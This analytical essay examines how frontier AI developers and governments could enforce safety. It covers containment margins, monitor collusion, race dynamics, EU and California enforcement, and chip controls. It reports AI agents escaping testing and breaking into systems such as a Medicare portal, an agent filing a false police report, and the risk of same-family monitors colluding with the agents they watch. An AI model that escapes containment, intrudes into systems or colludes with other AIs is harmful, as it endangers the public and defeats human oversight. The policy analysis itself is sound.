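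To have a safety margin, containment would have to withstand more than anyone expects the model to attempt. Testers can't always find a stronger attacker to check this, since a frontier model may be the strongest available. They can instead weaken the defenses, for example by giving the model the password to one barrier and checking that the others still hold.

Safety margins work well for wings because engineers know the loads and the loads don't grow. If the relevant measure were a model's time horizon, and it doubled every four months, a margin of one and a half would be used up in a little over two months. Engineers can also misjudge the worst case. Fukushima's operator had prepared the nuclear plant for a tsunami of 5.7 meters, but the one in 2011 was about 14 meters high. Unlike a tsunami, a capable model might also search for the weakest safeguard.

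Several safeguards together can provide a large margin of safety if they don't share a weakness. If each of three independent safeguards misses one attack in 100, all three will miss only one in a million. But if a tenth of the attacks that beat one safeguard exploit a flaw common to all three, at least one attack in 1,000 will get through. This could happen if a company used similar models as agents and as monitors, since they might share blind spots or collude. OpenAI has used GPT-5.4 to monitor agents from the same family. It says that it also uses other monitors, including older models, and that it needs to do more to measure the danger of collusion.

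Design requirements therefore work well for current models, because engineers can learn where the barriers are weak from the models' attempts to escape. They would work less well for superintelligence, because testers could not know whether they had imagined the worst it might do. Lawmakers would then have to decide whether a developer may proceed when the evidence is unclear. The rule that Kelsey applied to thalidomide would require the developer to wait, while the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would let it go ahead if it had cooperated with the tests.

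## Whether companies and governments would comply

An order to wait achieves little if the developer ignores it or a rival goes ahead. Managers who fear losing control of AI can still have commercial reasons to cut safety work, and governments can have similar reasons to let them.

### A race between two developers

Suppose two developers, A and B, must each decide whether to finish their safety work or cut it short. The table gives invented profits in billions of dollars, with A's profit first.

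| | B is careful | B cuts safety work |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| **A cuts safety work** | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

Both companies prefer that both be careful, since each then earns 6 instead of the 3 it earns if both cut safety work. But A earns 2 more by cutting safety work whatever B does: 8 instead of 6 if B is careful, and 3 instead of 1 if B is not. B faces the same choice, so both cut and end up with 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. These profits don't include the harm to everyone else, which could be far larger.

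A penalty deters a developer from cutting corners if the developer expects it to cost more than $2 billion. The expected cost is the fine multiplied by the chance that a regulator detects and proves the violation. If that chance is 10%, the fine must exceed $20 billion. California's maximum of $1 million per violation would make almost no difference. Even if the company was certain to be caught, the EU's maximum of 3% of turnover would exceed $2 billion only for a company with turnover above about $67 billion. An order to withdraw the model could deter more, because it would take away the sales that made cutting corners attractive.

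Now suppose A faces an expected penalty of $3 billion, but B is in a country that doesn't impose one. B cuts safety work as before. A stays careful, because cutting would leave it with nothing after the penalty, and earns $1 billion while B earns $8 billion. B's dangerous system still exists. A's government could raise its own company's profit from $1 billion to $3 billion by repealing the penalty, so the two governments face the same dilemma that the companies did.

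The outlook is better if developers fear a disaster enough. Suppose A thinks that cutting safety work while B is careful would add $3 billion to its own expected losses. A would then earn $5 billion by cutting and $6 billion by being careful, so it would prefer to be careful as long as B was. If A expected B to cut, it would still cut too, because the danger would exist whatever A did. In this version, the companies need reliable evidence about each other more than they need punishment. Amodei and Hassabis seem to see their situation this way, since both have said they would slow down if others did.

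*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, found in a model of an AI race that the danger grows with the number of competing teams. It can also grow when teams know more about each other's progress, because a team that knows it is slightly behind has a strong reason to take risks. This is a reason to make companies publish their precautions but report their capabilities confidentially.

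### Voluntary promises

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause the training of more capable models if it lacked adequate safeguards for them. It removed that promise from version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026. The company may still delay development if it has a significant lead and thinks the risk of catastrophe is serious, but it no longer promises to stop when competitors are close behind.

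Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research on the best models. It also said that the science of evaluation was too unsettled to show clearly when a model had become dangerous, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that no company could achieve the strictest safeguards alone. It replaced the old promise with a commitment to publish regular risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals.

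A developer that expects its rival to cut safety work would reason this way, and it may be right. But the old promise mattered most in a close race, which is the case Anthropic removed. In November, the company postponed its next main training run, which shows that it will sometimes wait without a promise, though it chose how long to wait.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. Several missed the deadline, and nobody could penalize them for it.

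The White House accord of September 2026 has the same weakness. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed it with President Trump, who called it "morally binding". It provides for internal controls and outside auditors, but no court can enforce it. The Associated Press reported that the accord left room for later regulation, though Trump has encouraged "self-policing". In the prisoner's dilemma, a company that breaks an unenforceable promise still earns 8 by cutting safety work. The accord could help companies that would be careful if they trusted each other, provided the auditors were independent and the companies published the auditors' findings.

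### The EU's first use of its powers

The European Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models on August 2, 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The breaches at OpenAI and Anthropic gave it an early reason to use these powers.

On October 9 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for digital technology, met the panel of scientific experts that advises the EU's AI Office. Bengio is a member of the panel. The office then asked Anthropic and OpenAI for information about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported the story on October 14.

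On December 4, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, or possibly in January. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Four months after the powers took effect, the only formal steps against the two companies were therefore these requests for information.

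Lawyers also dispute whether the AI Act applies at all, because it exempts research and testing (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). A Commission official told reporters that the EU would not apply the rules during testing, but would once a model got out of the test and affected the European market. On this reading, the law takes effect only after containment has failed. People familiar with the planned proceedings gave Bloomberg a more useful theory, that the breaches could show the companies failed to assess risks during internal research. Both companies have signed the code of practice, which covers the development stage, so the Commission has a reasonable case.

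The attack on Hugging Face ended about three weeks before the Commission could fine anyone, so OpenAI may argue that a fine would be retroactive. The Commission could avoid this objection by investigating the company's conduct since August. It must also consider Washington's reaction, because Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. If the United States threatened tariffs in response to a fine, European exporters would have a reason to lobby for leniency toward OpenAI.

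### California's law and California's lawsuit

The Midas Project, a nonprofit, has alleged that OpenAI violated SB 53 at least three times, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. In May OpenAI published the safety plan that the law requires. The plan says the company will place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers, including loss of control. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of them.

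OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which has no category for loss of control. If the allegations are correct and the state treats each release as one violation, the maximum penalty is $3 million. Disclosure at least worked as its supporters hoped, because a small outside group could compare what the company promised with what it published.

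California has apparently not penalized anyone under SB 53. When Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16 over the Hugging Face attack, he relied on older laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. The attack fits SB 53's definition of an incident badly because nobody was hurt, but the older laws don't require an injury. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and ignored signs that its agents had escaped. It also says OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that these are self-reported cases, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

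The state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two OpenAI organizations named in the suit, the total would be only $400,000. The state's other demands, that a court order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, are much more serious. No court has ruled yet.

AP's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said California's suit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He has a point, and four advocacy groups have sued more of the labs. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) also names Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX. The incidents it mentions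 include an AI agent filing a false report with the Philadelphia police.

The dispute over information may matter more than the penalties. Bonta's office served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September. The office says OpenAI has answered its subpoenas with a little public information, some blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Pusateri says the company has engaged constructively. If the state is right, a developer with a great deal to lose can slow the enforcement of even a legal demand for information.

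OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53. It wants the law to require monitoring of frontier models during training and evaluation for signs that they might break into other organizations' systems, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. In 2024 the company opposed SB 1047, the stricter bill that Newsom vetoed. The change makes commercial sense because OpenAI already does this monitoring, so the amendment would cost it little and would force its rivals to pay for monitoring too.

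### The intrusion into an Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI learned of the intrusion in August and told the Australian government on September 10, more than two months after it happened. News reports followed on September 23.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have broken any rule by taking so long. The intrusion hurt nobody, so it probably didn't count as an incident under California law, and New York's law doesn't take effect until January. The FRONTIER Act would require a report, but only to the US government. American disclosure laws give a foreign government no right to be told that an American company's agent has accessed its health records.

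A shorter deadline would also have left most of the delay in place, because a company can't report an intrusion it hasn't noticed. Reducing that part requires a duty to monitor, like the one OpenAI now supports.

### Who would enforce the rules

Regulators with the power to demand answers still need people who can judge whether the answers are true. The main public bodies differ widely in both power and expertise.

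| Body | Staff and money | Access to models |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year in 2025 | Depends largely on agreements with developers |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Up to $10 million from Congress in 2024, for its predecessor | Depends largely on agreements with developers |
| EU AI Office | About 125 staff in 2025, many of whom do not inspect models | Can demand documents and access, including to source code |

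The UK has the strongest technical team but can't compel developers to comply, and the EU, which can, has fewer specialists. A company in the FRONTIER Act's top tier would spend at least $10 billion on AI over three years, or about $3.3 billion a year. That is nearly 40 times the British institute's budget and more than 300 times the American allocation.

These bodies also depend on the companies for much of what they know. Even the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack worked within limits that OpenAI set. A regulator that upsets a developer may lose voluntary access to its next model, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer. Legal rights of access weaken this form of capture because access no longer depends on the developer's goodwill.

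A government can also be captured by depending on the AI industry for revenue. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. The money helped turn the state's deficit of several billion dollars into a surplus. California sued OpenAI anyway, perhaps partly because voters elect the attorney general separately from the governor, who has to balance the budget.

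American offshore drilling had a less independent regulator. Until 2010 the Minerals Management Service both collected the government's oil royalties and regulated rig safety. After an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon killed 11 workers and caused a huge oil spill, the government split the agency to separate safety inspection from royalty collection. The FRONTIER Act would combine similar roles by giving its emergency powers to the Commerce Department, which also promotes American business. Congress could instead give those powers to a separate agency.

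### What preemption would do to enforcement

States have been the most active enforcers in the United States. Besides California's suit, at least eight states have sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT harmed its users. Fifteen states have jointly demanded information about the Hugging Face attack, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Lau and colleagues add that Democrats gained attorney general offices in five states in November, including Texas and Ohio, and that many of the party's candidates promised to take on technology issues.

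How much of this would survive preemption depends on the federal law's wording. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would displace the safety-plan duties in SB 53, so allegations like the Midas Project's would have no basis in state law. California's lawsuit is more likely to survive because it relies on laws that apply to every business. OpenAI could still argue that a court order about how it tests models is in effect a state safety rule, and judges might disagree about that for years.

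Preemption would also leave enforcement to a single federal agency. Suppose that agency acts on half of serious violations, and three states each independently act on 30% of them. The chance that nobody acts on a given violation is then 0.5 × 0.7³, or about 17%, compared with 50% if only the federal agency may act. The real gain from letting states act would be smaller, since they tend to pursue the same well-known cases. State enforcement would help most when a federal administration was reluctant to confront the industry.

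Companies fairly complain about answering to dozens of officials, some of whom are running for higher office. Congress could address much of that complaint by writing one national rule and letting the states enforce it, as it did in the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998. That law allows state attorneys general to sue in federal court under the federal standard. Trahan's rewritten bill would go further by leaving stricter state laws in force.

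### Talks between the United States and China

No American enforcer, state or federal, can inspect a developer in China. In September the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI risks and to set up a channel for reporting incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), by the staff of ChinaTechNews.com, quotes both announcements. The White House said the next exchange would occur "by November 2026", and the Chinese government said "in November 2026".

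US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that Trump's meeting with Xi Jinping in Shenzhen would advance the two countries' dialogue on AI. He expected them to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The leaders met for an hour on November 19. Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control. Trump told the wider summit that the United States opposed global rules that might hold AI back, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent said the next day that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). President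 Biden and Xi had reached a narrower understanding about nuclear weapons in 2024.

It is unclear whether officials also held the formal exchange due by November. China's commerce ministry announced that a new trade board had held its first meeting on November 13. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* mentions that meeting but no similar one on AI. On the day the leaders met, the details of the incident channel were still unsettled, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*.

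The channel could still be useful. If a swarm of American AI agents broke into Chinese hospitals, the Chinese government might mistake it for an attack by the US government, and a quick explanation could prevent retaliation. But the US government would first have to know about the incident. If OpenAI had taken as long to notice and report an intrusion in China as it did in Australia, the US government couldn't have explained it for more than two months. The September announcements also don't limit what either country may build.

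### The record of chip controls

Without an agreement, the United States can try to slow Chinese developers by denying them advanced chips, but this depends heavily on whether Washington wants to do it. In December 2025, the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 11, 2026, according to licensing records published by a House committee chairman. These included 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

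If each of these chips were as fast as an H100 and ran at 40% of its maximum speed, together they could complete 10^26 operations in just over three days. None had shipped by May, and Nvidia said in November that it had stopped sending H200s to China. Still, the government had been willing to license enough computing power for many frontier training runs.

Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer, shows how enforcement can fail abroad. The company faces allegations that it helped supply restricted chips to China. Commerce Department agents investigated it for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and in late 2025 the case went to the Justice Department. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure. It did not add Megaspeed to the Entity List, which restricts a company's access to American technology, until November 23, 2026, less than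 four weeks after the *New York Times* covered the company on its front page.

Chinese developers could also rent restricted chips in overseas data centers without bringing them into China. The Commerce Department issued an interim rule against this on November 16. Nvidia has since said it will require some foreign cloud companies to verify where their chips are. That would help inspectors find the hardware, but it wouldn't show who was using it or for what.

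Chip controls probably slow Chinese developers down, and Congress may soon tighten them. But they are a poor basis for a global safety rule, because a worldwide limit would have to apply to American chips too. China also has less reason to accept American inspectors while the United States is trying to keep it behind.

### Why the Montreal Protocol worked

Governments have occasionally overcome a dilemma of this kind. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they agreed to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were used in refrigerators and spray cans and destroy the ozone layer. Every country eventually joined, and they have phased out about 99% of the substances the treaty controls.

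The US government estimated that the Montreal Protocol would benefit Americans more than 60 times as much as it cost them even if no other country took part, as Cass Sunstein recounts in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007). Ozone loss causes skin cancer, and the United States made so much of the world's ozone-depleting CFCs that cutting its own output would help. As in the two-developer example, each side had to choose whether to be careful, but here the United States was better off being careful even if the other side was not. Few governments believe they would benefit from acting alone on AI, since a country that stopped alone would give up the benefits and still face the danger from everyone else.

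CFC manufacturers also had other products to sell. DuPont, the largest, came to support international limits in 1986 and expected to make money from substitutes. AI companies have no known substitute that would provide all the expected benefits of superintelligence without the risk, although specialized systems might provide some of them.

Scientists can detect violations of the ban on CFCs by measuring the atmosphere. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the discovery. The scientists did not need China's permission to take these measurements. An undeclared data center could not be caught training an AI model this way, because a training run releases nothing that a distant laboratory could detect.

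AI does share one of the treaty's conditions, which is that members can use trade to give other countries a reason to join. Members of the protocol banned trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside. A coalition on AI could supply advanced chips only to its members, because so few companies can make the chips or the machines that produce them. The coalition would have to keep to that policy for years, and American policy on chip sales has changed direction repeatedly.

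Negotiators signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had firmly established that CFCs caused the ozone hole over Antarctica. It first required only a 50% cut in the main CFCs, and in 1990 they strengthened it to a complete phase-out. Governments negotiating over AI could also start with a weak agreement and tighten it later. But ozone loss develops over decades, and if AI took over its own development as quickly as Chan and colleagues think possible, governments might have only months to replace the weak agreement with a strict one.
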